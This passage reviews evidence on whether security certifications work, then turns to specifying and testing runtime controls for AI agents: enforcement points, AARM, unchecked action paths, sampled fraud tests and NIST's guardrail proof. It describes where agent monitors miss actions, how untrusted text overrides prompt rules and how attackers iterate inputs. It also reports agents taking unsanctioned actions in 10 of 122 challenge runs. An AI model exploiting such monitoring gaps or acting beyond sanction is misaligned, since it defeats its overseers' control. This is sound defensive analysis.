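In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) tested whether products examined more thoroughly under Common Criteria had fewer flaws. They collected the public documents for 5,356 certificates and matched the products to the National Vulnerability Database, an American list of publicly known flaws.

Entries in the database give the vendor, name and version of each affected product in a standard format. The researchers' program compared these details with the title of each certificate and accepted a match only if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89 per cent of them correct.

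The program found known flaws in 362 products. About 59 per cent of the flaws became public after certification, so the laboratory could not have found them by searching the database. The rest were already public, although some products may have included a fix. The analysis excluded smartcards because the smartcard industry mostly reports flaws elsewhere.

They then calculated rank correlations between the level of each requirement and the flaws found while the certificate was valid. A correlation of −1 would mean products held to a higher level always had fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship.

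| What the level measures | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02, could be chance | −0.28 |
| How much of the product the vendor keeps under version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| How well the vendor controls versions | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Search for vulnerabilities | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Share of functions tested | −0.03, could be chance | −0.33 |
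| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Products that were examined more deeply had nearly as many known flaws as the others, but their flaws tended to be less severe. Products subject to requirements for fixing reported flaws did not have fewer or milder flaws. This may reflect better detection, since vendors with a good process for handling flaws probably publish more of them.

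The correlations can't show that the examination made the flaws milder. The study had no uncertified products for comparison, and vendors that pay for a deep examination may write better software anyway or submit simpler products.

The program also counted flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never examined. For one certified network camera, the evaluation assumed that attackers could not connect anything to the local network. A flaw in the camera's network connection still matters to a buyer, so it makes sense to count it when judging the product, but it is weak evidence of how well the laboratory did its work.

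Certification did not always lead to quick repairs. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 official updates to certified products with known flaws. One vendor took three years to fix three flaws that were already public when its product was first certified. Other updates dismissed flaws as outside the certificate's scope and gave the reasoning only in a confidential report.

### The ROCA flaw in certified chips

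One of the few smartcard flaws in the database is ROCA, which became public in 2017. It was in a software library that the chip maker Infineon supplied with its security chips to generate RSA keys, which people use to sign documents and prove their identity. Each key pair is built from two large secret prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. Infineon's library chose primes with a hidden pattern, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. An attacker with enough computing power could therefore work out the private key from the public one.

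Laboratories had examined the chips at high assurance levels but missed the flaw. The vendor does not seem to have avoided scrutiny by leaving the library out of the scope, since certificates listed it by its version number, 1.02.013.

Estonia's national identity cards used one of the affected chips. On June 20, 2017, an affected organisation in Austria warned EU countries. The warning named two card products and the company that had put them together, but not Infineon. The Estonian government learned that its own cards were vulnerable only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

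Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the problem through the certificates. From the two products in the Austrian warning, they identified two certified chips, which more than 100 other certificates referred to. This search missed Estonia's card, which used a different chip with the same library. They found the card only by starting again from every chip that contained version 1.02.013 of the library, and an expert had to work out that the library was what the products had in common.

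Certification failed to catch the ROCA flaw, but its public records made the affected products easier to find. The researchers' program linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred to those 16.

Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, went on to map how certified products depend on one another. They searched the documents of 5,394 products for references to other certificates. Some references indicate that one product contains another, while others only mention an older version. They trained a program that used the surrounding text to tell the two kinds apart, and it was right about nine times in ten.

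About 62 per cent of smartcards reused something from another certified product, compared with 3 per cent of products unrelated to smartcards. By November 2023, the ten most relied-on components affected 23 per cent of all smartcards with valid certificates. An Infineon chip with the ROCA library had the most dependants in the collection, with 77 other products relying on it directly or indirectly. The researchers checked 245 links to such components by hand and found that the product actually contained the component in 69 per cent of cases. A serious flaw in a component would therefore probably reach most, but not all, of its dependent products.

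Sharing components is sensible because a laboratory can examine the shared part thoroughly once, but one missed flaw can undermine dozens of certificates. Sharing also makes failure counts hard to interpret, because ROCA's 16 certificates represent one mistake, not 16.

Old certificates for components add to the risk. German and Dutch rules call for a new evaluation of the oldest part of a layered product every 18 months. Only 1 per cent of component certificates in the Dutch scheme exceeded this limit, compared with 23 per cent in the German scheme, though some re-evaluations may be missing from the public record.

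### What Cyber Essentials' five controls would stop

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that began in 2014 and aims to protect organisations from common, unsophisticated attacks over the internet. It requires five controls:

- firewalls that block unnecessary connections;
- secure configuration, such as changing default passwords;
- user accounts that give people only the access they need;
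- protection against malicious software;
- prompt security updates.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year, and some government contracts require one. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations were certified in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible. Such a small group is unlikely to be typical of eligible organisations.

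Two groups of researchers have studied what the controls can stop. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined a random sample of 200 publicly known flaws and the computers and working practices of four small firms. It found that 137 of the flaws applied to at least one firm. In the researchers' judgement, the five controls would fully deal with 95 of these (69 per cent), partly deal with 40 (29 per cent) and do nothing about two. In most of the partial cases, the firm would stay exposed until the software's maker released a fix.

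The researchers did not attack the firms, and they assumed that each firm would apply the controls almost perfectly. They also left out insiders, targeted attacks and tricks such as phishing emails. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites an earlier report of this work for the claim that the controls mitigated 99 per cent of flaws. That figure includes partly solved cases as well as fully solved ones.

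Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, instead studied 45 real incidents, including nine ransomware attacks, using reports from a security company. For each incident, they drew a tree of the attacker's steps and marked where a control could have blocked them. They judged that the five controls alone would have stopped 17 of the incidents in the first phase of the attack. Stopping the other 28 would also have required measures outside the scheme, such as staff training or monitoring.

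The results are less encouraging than the earlier ones, partly because the question was harder. Phishing, which the first study left out, was common among the 45 incidents. Software updates, the most useful control in the first study, were relevant to only 19 of them. The sample may also make the controls look weaker than they are, because security companies rarely investigate attacks that a firewall stops. But the researchers knew how each attack had unfolded, which makes it easier to see where a control would have helped.

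Both studies support the choice of controls, at least for firms that apply them properly, but neither shows that certified firms do so. *Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis at the University of Strathclyde, examined every question about scope and controls in the basic assessment and every test in Cyber Essentials Plus. It concluded that customers could not rely on either certificate as independent assurance, and that the scheme had particular problems in large organisations.

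### Claims and incidents at certified firms

The most striking evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance. Certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy, according to 2022 data in Pye Tait's evaluation, which the UK government published in 2024. A newer figure is 92 per cent. In a speech published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improved security.

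The comparison doesn't prove that. Neither figure comes with the number of claims or is adjusted for differences between the firms, and claims are rare enough that a few could change the percentage considerably. The newer figure comes from the provider of the scheme's free insurance, according to Anne W (2024), who heads industry assurance at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This insurance is available to smaller certified organisations and covers up to £25,000. Some may forget they have it or claim on a larger policy instead, whereas a firm that chose and paid for its cover is more likely to use it.

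Still, selection would have to be extreme to explain a 92 per cent gap alone. In the example at the start of this section, even if every certified firm were careful and every uncertified one careless, the certified firms would have only two-thirds fewer breaches. To produce a 92 per cent gap with that same split, careless firms would have to make more than 12 times as many claims as careful ones. The certificate, or the work of earning it, probably accounts for some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

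Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not measure breaches, because few organisations suffer them often and many are reluctant to disclose them. Of the holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them from common threats. Holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never held a certificate.

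These answers are better evidence of awareness than of safety. Pye Tait reached the holders largely through the companies that had certified them, and only 6 per cent of the uncertified organisations it telephoned took part. Most holders also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. Pye Tait suggests that they may be overconfident, or may have been inclined to be secure anyway. If the holders are right, the certificate made much less difference to their security than the insurance figures imply.

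The evidence about suppliers is just as uncertain. Clark said that organisations requiring their suppliers to be certified "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". In the survey, only 8 per cent of holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage supplier risks, while 35 per cent had not and 57 per cent found it too hard to tell.

A better test is a company that requires all its partners to get certified, because the certified group is then not limited to careful partners who volunteered. The wealth manager St James's Place did this with Cyber Essentials Plus. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* quotes the company as reporting about 80 per cent fewer security incidents. This is promising, but IASME runs the scheme, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time. A comparison with similar firms over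 the same years would help to separate the effect of certification from the effect of those improvements.

### ISO 27001 and website seals

ISO 27001 is much harder to test because its certificates differ so much in scope and controls. Gandal and colleagues cite Toftegaard's 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found mixed effects on technical security. Grid operators are fairly similar to one another, so comparing them is more useful than comparing, say, a bank with a software company.

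Investors don't seem convinced that certification makes companies more secure. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security*, looked at whether companies' share prices moved more than expected around the time they gained a certificate. Prices tended to rise after Cyber Essentials awards (145 cases) and fall after ISO 27001 certifications (76 cases). But share prices are a poor measure of security, because investors may have been reacting to the cost of ISO 27001 or to new business that a Cyber Essentials certificate made possible.

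The best-known counterexample is Equifax, the American credit bureau. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev report in *The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* that it held an ISO 27001 certificate in 2017, when a breach exposed the data of more than 147 million people. The standard requires organisations to track and deal with new vulnerabilities, but Equifax's staff had failed to fix a known one. Some subsidiaries had relied on the certificate instead of carrying out proper security reviews. The case shows that a certificate can discourage other checks, though a single breach cannot show how often certified firms fail.

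Danylak and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 437 people imagined working for a certified cloud company. Those who believed more strongly that the company could lose customers by breaking the standard's rules were less willing to follow those rules, which surprised the researchers. Fear of a security breach had the opposite effect. If real employees react the same way, a firm that seeks a certificate mainly to please its customers may get less security from it. However, the participants only said what they would do in an invented situation.

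Researchers have tested website security seals more directly. Unlike TRUSTe's privacy seal, these seals are supposed to show that a company has scanned a site for weaknesses. In *Clubbing Seals*, Van Goethem and colleagues (2014) attacked nine websites that displayed such seals, with permission, and found serious flaws in seven of them, spending no more than a working day on each. They also built a shop with known flaws, and even the best seal company found fewer than half of them. Nine sites are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the attacks had no comparison group of unsealed sites. The study is good evidence that the scans were shallow, but it does not show whether sites with seals suffered more or fewer breaches.

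The researchers found that a seal could help attackers. Some seal providers removed the seal from any site that failed a scan, so an attacker watching for removals could tell which sites had unfixed problems.

### How strong the evidence is

| Finding | How researchers reached it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security measures reduce incidents | Instrumental variable, 993 firms | Moderate, but not about certificates |
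| Cyber Essentials' controls can stop many common attacks | Expert judgement on 137 flaws and 45 incidents | Moderate, if firms apply the controls properly |
| Firms with Cyber Essentials make fewer claims | Comparison without published adjustments | Weak, despite the large gap |
| Deeper Common Criteria examinations go with milder flaws | Correlation among certified products | Weak as evidence of cause |
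| ISO 27001 improves security | Mixed results from Norway; share prices | No consistent effect |
| Website seals identify secure sites | Attacks on nine sites and a test shop | Moderate evidence that scans miss serious flaws |

The case that certification improved security is strongest for Cyber Essentials. Its controls address common attacks, and the gap in insurance claims between certified and uncertified organisations is hard to explain by selection alone. The case is weaker for the higher Common Criteria levels, because the milder flaws in those products could simply reflect better vendors. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of breaches at similar firms with and without SOC 2 or FedRAMP.

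None of these studies assigned certificates at random, unlike the Gujarat experiment, which randomly assigned pollution auditors. Cyber Essentials could assign some certificates at random without denying anyone a certificate they would otherwise have bought. The scheme has already paid for 311 small, vulnerable organisations to get Cyber Essentials Plus. If it offered free places to more organisations than it could certify at once, it could choose the first recipients by lottery and compare their incidents with those of the organisations still waiting.

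Such a trial would have to be fairly large, because most firms go a year without a breach. If 5 per cent of uncertified firms suffered a breach each year, and certification halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 firms in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to install the same monitoring in both groups, or the certified firms might report more breaches simply because they had learned to look for them.

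## How runtime controls on agents can be specified and tested

A standard has to define what an assessor should test before researchers can find out whether certified agents do less harm. Several proposals from 2026 try to define this for runtime controls. In each, a policy enforcement point outside the AI model checks every action before it takes effect. The proposals differ on how far the enforcement point should try to judge whether an action makes sense.

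### An order for gloves

A technician asks the purchasing agent for 60 boxes of protective gloves, and the agent finds them at a permitted vendor for $1,240. The company has already spent $17,900 of its $20,000 limit this month. The order goes through five steps:

1. The agent sends the enforcement point a structured request that gives the vendor, item, quantity, price and delivery address.
2. The enforcement point checks which agent sent the request, which employee the agent is acting for, and whether both have permission to order workshop supplies.
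3. It applies the company's rules. The vendor is on the list, and the order would bring the month's total to $19,140, which is within the limit. But the price is above $1,000, so a person has to approve it.
4. It holds the order until the purchasing manager approves it, then sends it to the vendor.
5. It writes a log entry with the order, the rule that applied, the decision, the manager's name, the time and the result.

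*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that control agents' actions, follows a similar sequence. It lists five decisions that such a system must be able to make.

| Decision | Example for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Allow | A $300 order of gloves from a permitted vendor |
| Deny | Any order to an unlisted vendor |
| Modify | An order with express delivery, changed to standard delivery |
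| Ask a human | The $1,240 order |
| Defer | An order that arrives while the vendor list is unavailable |

A deferred order waits for missing information, not for a person's judgement. If the information doesn't arrive in time, AARM's default is to deny the order.

Held orders can also lead to spending over the limit. Suppose the agent places a second order, for $900, while the manager is at lunch. If the enforcement point does not count the held order, it will allow the second one, bringing the total to $18,800. The manager's approval of the gloves would then raise the total to $20,040. The enforcement point therefore has to reserve money for held orders or check the limit again after the approval. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor for this kind of check that calculates the new total, tests it against the rules, and records it only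 if the order is allowed.

The approval must also apply to one exact order. Under the design in *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), the manager's approval would not cover the gloves if the vendor raised the price to $1,310 after approval, and the system would have to refuse the order or decide again. If the manager says no, the enforcement point has to tell the agent. *Kairos* (2026) points out that the agent may otherwise continue as if the action had taken place. The technician would then wait for gloves that nobody ordered.

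AARM requires a cryptographic signature on each log entry and recommends linking a session's records so that anyone can detect later changes. A signature can't show that the software writing the log is the version the assessor tested. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes TRACE as offering hardware-attested evidence about running agents, which could help show that the versions match.

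### Can it meet the reference monitor's requirements?

The enforcement point is a reference monitor for orders, so it must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to analyse, as the Anderson panel required.

A company can prevent tampering only if it keeps the rules outside the model. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which reports 13 experiments on three coding agents, explains that the model reads a rule in the prompt in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control, so the text can override the rule. The purchasing agent must also be unable to edit the vendor list, the limits or the enforcement point's software.

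The size requirement is realistic for simple rules, because a program that compares a price with a limit can be very short. *Agenra* (2026) goes further and proves properties of its authorisation software in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs. The proofs do not cover the ordinary code that passes requests to the verified part, or the people who approve actions. The software checks that an approval exists and has not been used, but not whether the approver judged the order correctly.

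An enforcement point is no longer small if it uses another language model to check whether an order looks sensible. Nobody can analyse that model completely, and its input still includes text that the agent controls.

Making sure that every action goes through the monitor is usually the hardest part. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system built to control what agents do with their tools, first claimed that the system checked all 123 paths between an agent and the computer. The paper withdrew that claim after a new count found 59 paths, of which the system checked 43. Even a system designed for this purpose fell short, so an assessor should not accept a supplier's word that its monitor checks every action.

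The purchasing agent can meet this requirement for payments more simply if only the enforcement point holds the vendor passwords and payment details, because the agent then can't pay a vendor directly. The assessor would still need to list every other way the agent could commit the company's money, including by email, and check that each one is either blocked or under the same control. An agent with a few narrow tools could probably meet all three requirements. One that can write and run its own programs on a connected computer is much less likely to meet them, because nobody can easily list everything those programs might do.

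### What AARM specifies

Errico published AARM in February 2026. Vanta, a compliance software company, donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, that April (Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). The specification defines an action as a tuple:

a = (t, op, p, id, ctx, ts)

In the glove order, t is the ordering tool, op is "place order", p contains details such as the vendor and price, id identifies the technician and the agent, ctx is the history of the session, and ts is the time. A policy takes an action and the session's history and returns one of the five decisions.

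The history lets the system catch actions that fixed rules would allow. If the technician asked for gloves and the agent tries to buy a $900 laptop from a permitted vendor, the order breaks none of the company's rules but doesn't match the request. AARM calls this a "context-dependent deny". It has three other categories: actions that the rules normally forbid but the user has clearly asked for, cases too uncertain to decide, and actions that the system must always block.

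To measure how far an agent has drifted from a request, Errico suggests this formula:

distance = 1 − cosine(embed(request), embed(action))

The embed function turns text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, which makes the distance 0. Errico leaves the cut-off to each company and gives no measurements of how well the formula separates good actions from bad ones. A laptop order might score 0.5 with one embedding model and 0.7 with another, so two assessors would have no common basis for calling the result a failure.

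This formula is optional, but AARM's six core requirements include checking actions against the user's intent. The other five are intercepting every action before it happens, keeping a history, supporting the five decisions, producing signed records and identifying who is responsible. Each requirement has a short test. For interception, the tester sets a rule that forbids an action, submits that action, and confirms that the system blocks it and writes a record. This is a good test of the rule, but it checks only one action on one path, and the requirement is to intercept every action on every path. The test would not have detected the 16 unchecked paths in *Governed MCP*.

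What a system is likely to miss depends on where its developers put it.

| Position of the control | What it may not see |
|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Actions that do not use the gateway, such as direct database connections |
| Code inside the agent's own software | Tools that developers did not connect to the control |
| The core of the operating system | The meaning of an action, since a purchase looks like any other network connection |
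| A connection provided by the vendor of a hosted agent | Anything the vendor does not pass on |

Errico accepts that a control in the operating system alone cannot meet the core requirements. AARM's website lists 11 classes of attack and states that a conforming product addresses all of them. The paper is more careful, stating that the system only partly addresses three of these classes, including attacks that spread from one agent to another, and cannot fully prevent the corruption of an agent's memory.

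To claim conformance, a supplier completes a testing protocol, runs its product with real agents and submits the evidence to AARM's working group. AARM's *Conformance Requirements* promises a report within 14 days. There is no separate certification body, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* welcomes technology providers as members, so a supplier's reviewers could include its competitors or business partners. Airia (2026) has already advertised its conforming product as "independently verified". A buyer should ask whether anyone outside the company ran the tests or the reviewers only read the company's results.

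### Rules that depend on earlier actions

The monthly spending limit is a simple example of a rule that depends on history. A $900 order is acceptable when the company has spent $10,000 and unacceptable when it has spent $19,500, even though the order is identical. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled *Policies on Paths*, define a general form for such rules:

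π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Each rule takes four inputs: the agent (A), its sequence of actions so far (P), its proposed next action (s\*), and information shared between agents (Σ), such as how much the company's other purchasing agents have spent. The rule returns the probability that the proposed action would break it. The same inputs must always produce the same number, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

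Ordinary access permissions are a special case that ignores the path. They can allow or forbid the purchasing agent to read confidential quotes and to email vendors, but they can't express the rule that an agent that has read one vendor's quote must not then email that vendor's rivals. Prompt instructions don't fit the definition because they make a bad action less likely without checking whether it is about to happen.

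When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Suppose the agent has read a quote with a sensitivity of 3 on a scale of 5 and wants to send an email outside the company. One of their example rules would return a score of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. If a second rule returns 0.1 because the task has already taken many steps, the combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.64. The company chooses the scores at which the system lets an action through, pauses it for help or stops the task. It also sets a risk budget, which limits the expected number of tasks that end in a violation across all its agents. The aim is to complete as much useful work as possible within that budget, so blocking everything would not count as success.

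The combined score has at least two problems. Twenty rules that each returned only 0.05 would also produce about 0.64, so the system might stop an action that no single rule scored as risky. The formula treats the rules as independent, so if two rules depend on the same fact, it effectively counts that fact twice.

Nobody has checked the scores against real violations. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and all three are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a product based on these ideas. For now, the product treats scores as signs of severity, so 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance of a violation. Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not learn to plan around the scores, which they admit is a fragile assumption. An assessor could confirm that the calculation is correct and repeatable, but not yet whether a company's risk budget matches its actual risk.

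### Which requirements belong in a runtime rule

Not every requirement needs a score or can become a rule. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for deciding where each one belongs. The first step is to rewrite the requirement with seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the vendor list, the agent (a) creates a purchase order (x) that affects a vendor's record (r), on condition that the vendor is on the approved list (φ). The system allows or denies the order (δ) and produces a signed record (ε), and the purchasing department is responsible for the rule (o). Trying to fill in these parts makes it easy to spot a requirement that has no condition or no responsible department.

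Koch then asks whether the system can observe the relevant facts before the action, whether the rule is clear, how much human judgement it needs, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The answers determine whether the requirement should limit the agent's design, become a runtime rule, go to a person or be checked in a later audit. Many requirements need more than one of these. Koch's example is a purchasing agent with an approval threshold of €5,000. The last column of the table, which is not Koch's, shows how an assessor could test each requirement.

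| Requirement | Suitability as a runtime rule | Where Koch puts it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders go only to approved vendors | High | Design limit and runtime rule | Submit orders to listed and unlisted vendors |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Runtime rule that calls a person | Submit orders just below, at and above the threshold |
| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | High to medium | Design limit and runtime rule | Compare its permissions with its tasks, then try forbidden actions |
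| Supplier rankings are fair and open to challenge | Low | Design, audit and human review | Experts review a sample of rankings |
| Someone can trace and replay every change | Medium to high | Runtime logging and later audit | Reconstruct a sample of orders from the log |

The method is a design guide that Koch has not tested on working agents. Two people could still disagree about whether a requirement is clear enough to become a rule. But the method helps prevent the common mistake of writing a requirement like "the agent shall buy fairly" into a standard and expecting an enforcement point to enforce it.

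### Exact tests

Some requirements have a right answer for every input. If the rule is that a person must approve any order above $1,000, the enforcement point should allow an order for $1,000.00 and hold one for $1,000.01. A short list of difficult cases, such as refunds, foreign currencies, missing prices and orders that arrive at the same moment, would test this better than thousands of random orders, few of which would fall near the threshold. The assessor can also read the code, or ask for a proof if the rule is important enough.

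Wu and colleagues show what such a test suite might look like. They built a small system for authorising bank transfers and gave it 34 fixed cases and 15 tests in which something changed during a transfer, such as an alteration after approval. The system gave the specified answer every time. In each of 100 further trials, 32 processes tried to use the same approval at once, and exactly one succeeded.

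They also ran 100 trials in which one process cancelled an approval while another tried to use it, and every trial ended in a valid state. A similar test would suit the purchasing agent's stop mechanism.

These are the developers' own tests of one small system, and they don't show that the system is ready for real payments. Wu and colleagues also state that a system can pass every test even if the evidence it receives is false, the user's request was recorded wrongly, or the agent has another way to make a payment.

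Exact checks need not slow an agent down much. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) measured less than 10 milliseconds for a complete policy decision on one machine. Errico only estimates the delay for AARM, at under a millisecond for fixed rules and tens to hundreds of milliseconds if the system also calculates the distance from the request.

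### What 300 successful trials show

Nobody can list every possible fraudulent invoice, and the same model may judge the same invoice differently on two attempts. An assessor can therefore only test the agent on a sample and estimate how often it fails to recognise fraud.

If the agent catches all 300 fraudulent invoices in a test, and the trials are independent, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)³⁰⁰ chance of catching all 300, which falls below 5 per cent when p is above about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

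| Highest failure rate the assessor wants to allow | Trials needed with no failures | Average failures in 10,000 actions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

A perfect score in 300 trials is therefore consistent with 100 missed frauds in every 10,000 fraudulent invoices. The agent may be much better than that, but the test can't show it. If it missed one of the 300 invoices, the upper bound would rise to about 1.6 per cent.

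*AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times and that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. That is a rate of 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15 per cent. The interval is only a guide, because the runs used several models that may have had different failure rates.

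Software that monitors an agent also makes mistakes. Koch cites a test in which leading models, without special safeguards, recognised fewer than 60 per cent of high-risk actions on websites. Another study found that checking each step reduced harmful tool use under attack by 65 per cent on average, leaving about a third of it. Newer models may do better, but a supplier would have to show this with its own tests.

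The 1 per cent bound also depends on the trials being independent. If the assessor made the 300 invoices by changing the names and dates on 30 templates, the agent might treat all ten versions of a template the same way. The effective number of trials would then be closer to 30 than 300, and the bound would rise to about 10 per cent.

Attackers cause a more serious problem because they look for invoices that cause failures, whereas an assessor's sample estimates the average failure rate over a certain mix of invoices. Even if each attempt had a 0.1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should do better. After finding an invoice that works, the attacker may be able to use it against every company with the same agent.

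Conditions also change without an attacker. A company that starts buying from foreign vendors will receive invoices in new languages and formats, and the old sample may not represent them well. The exact tests are affected much less, because the rule for orders above $1,000 works the same way whoever wrote the invoice, as long as the enforcement point receives the correct price.

### NIST's June 2026 result

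NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a mathematical proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. According to NIST, it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the proof on June 9 and presented it as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continuously instead of approving them once.

An earlier version of *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a possible proof of it. The checker accepts the statement only if it is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length. A policy blocks some of these prompts, and the set of blocked prompts is infinite because anyone can make a prompt longer. The main theorem is that every such checker will fail to verify some true statement.

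The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n", where n is some large number, and goes as follows:

1. There are only finitely many programs of length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
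2. Now write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some prompt. The program then outputs that prompt.
3. This program can be short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store n, and a number like one million takes about 20 bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n.
4. If the program ever finished, it would have output a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept the statement, even for the infinitely many prompts that make it true.

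Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow from these steps. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt. A guardrail can block the prompt without this information, and the prompts used in the proof come from the set that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that refuses every prompt would be useless, but it is also a counterexample, because no prompt can get past it.

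A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, but it uses the same kind of statement and so leaves the same gap. However, Vassilev points out a practical difficulty that doesn't depend on a theorem. Even with a length limit, there are far too many possible prompts to test them all.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) comes closer to what NIST wants to show, because it requires a guardrail to be useful as well as safe. It proves that no algorithm for deciding which programs an agent may run can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one, if "dangerous" depends on what the programs do. This limits guardrails for agents that write their own code. It doesn't apply to the purchasing agent's spending limit, because comparing a price with a number doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

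Neither result shows how often guardrails fail or how much an attack costs, so a company can't use them to decide how often to test. They also don't show that updates help, since an updated set of guardrails is still finite and has the same theoretical limits. The better argument for continuous monitoring is practical and doesn't depend on Gödel. Vassilev cites tests in which prompt-based attacks on agents succeeded almost every time, and suggests that regular updates can make new attacks too expensive for most attackers. That is plausible, but it depends on evidence about attacks and their costs.

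NIST's practical advice is sound even though the proof supports it only weakly. NIST recommends teams that search for new attacks, continuous updates against the attacks they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. The purchasing agent's spending limit is an example of the last. Even if an attacker fools the model completely, the limit caps the month's orders at $20,000, as long as every order goes through the enforcement point.

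### When to test again

A one-off approval can stay valid for a part that hasn't changed. If the supplier replaces the model but leaves the enforcement point alone, the tests of the $1,000 threshold still apply, but the results on fraudulent invoices do not. For much more general systems, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly argues that a check at one fixed moment is possible, but that no algorithm can extend the result to changes the system later makes to itself.

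| Change | What is now out of date | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Estimates of how well the agent judges invoices and requests | Sampled tests, including simulated attacks |
| New instructions in the prompt | The same estimates | Sampled tests, starting with the tasks the change affects |
| New tool, or permission to run code | The list of ways the agent can act | A search for unchecked paths, then sampled tests with the tool |
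| Higher limit or wider permissions | Tests of the old limit, and the largest possible loss | Exact tests at the new limit, and a new decision on acceptable loss |
| New version of the enforcement point | Exact tests and any proof of the old code | All exact tests, including simultaneous orders |
| New approval screen | Evidence that the manager sees the real order | A comparison of displayed and sent orders, and a trial with real approvers |

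Under these rules, the supplier in the first section would repeat the invoice tests after its model change in March, look for new payment paths after adding a tool in April, and test the approvals after changing the approval screen in May. It wouldn't need a full assessment after each change.

A company also needs to detect when an agent has changed. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a hash, a short code calculated from the agent's definition, when the company registers the agent. The system recalculates the hash before each task and doesn't start the task if the hashes differ. Any change to the definition, however small, causes a mismatch, so someone still has to decide which tests a change requires. The check may also miss a model update if the provider keeps the model's name the same. A standard could address this by requiring providers to announce new versions.

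Joshi and colleagues describe a slower change, in which financial firms relax an agent's approval rules a little at a time until it has far more authority than anyone originally agreed to. Suppose the purchasing agent's approval threshold goes from $1,000 to $1,250, then to $1,600 and $2,000. A standard that required a new test only for increases above 30 per cent would not require one at any of these steps, even though together they double the threshold. The standard should compare each new threshold with the one in place at the last test.

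Urgent repairs to the enforcement point should not have to wait for an assessor. If they did, customers would have to choose between keeping a known flaw and installing an uncertified repair, as agencies do under FIPS 140. The supplier could instead run the exact tests automatically, install the repair, and have the assessor check the results afterwards.

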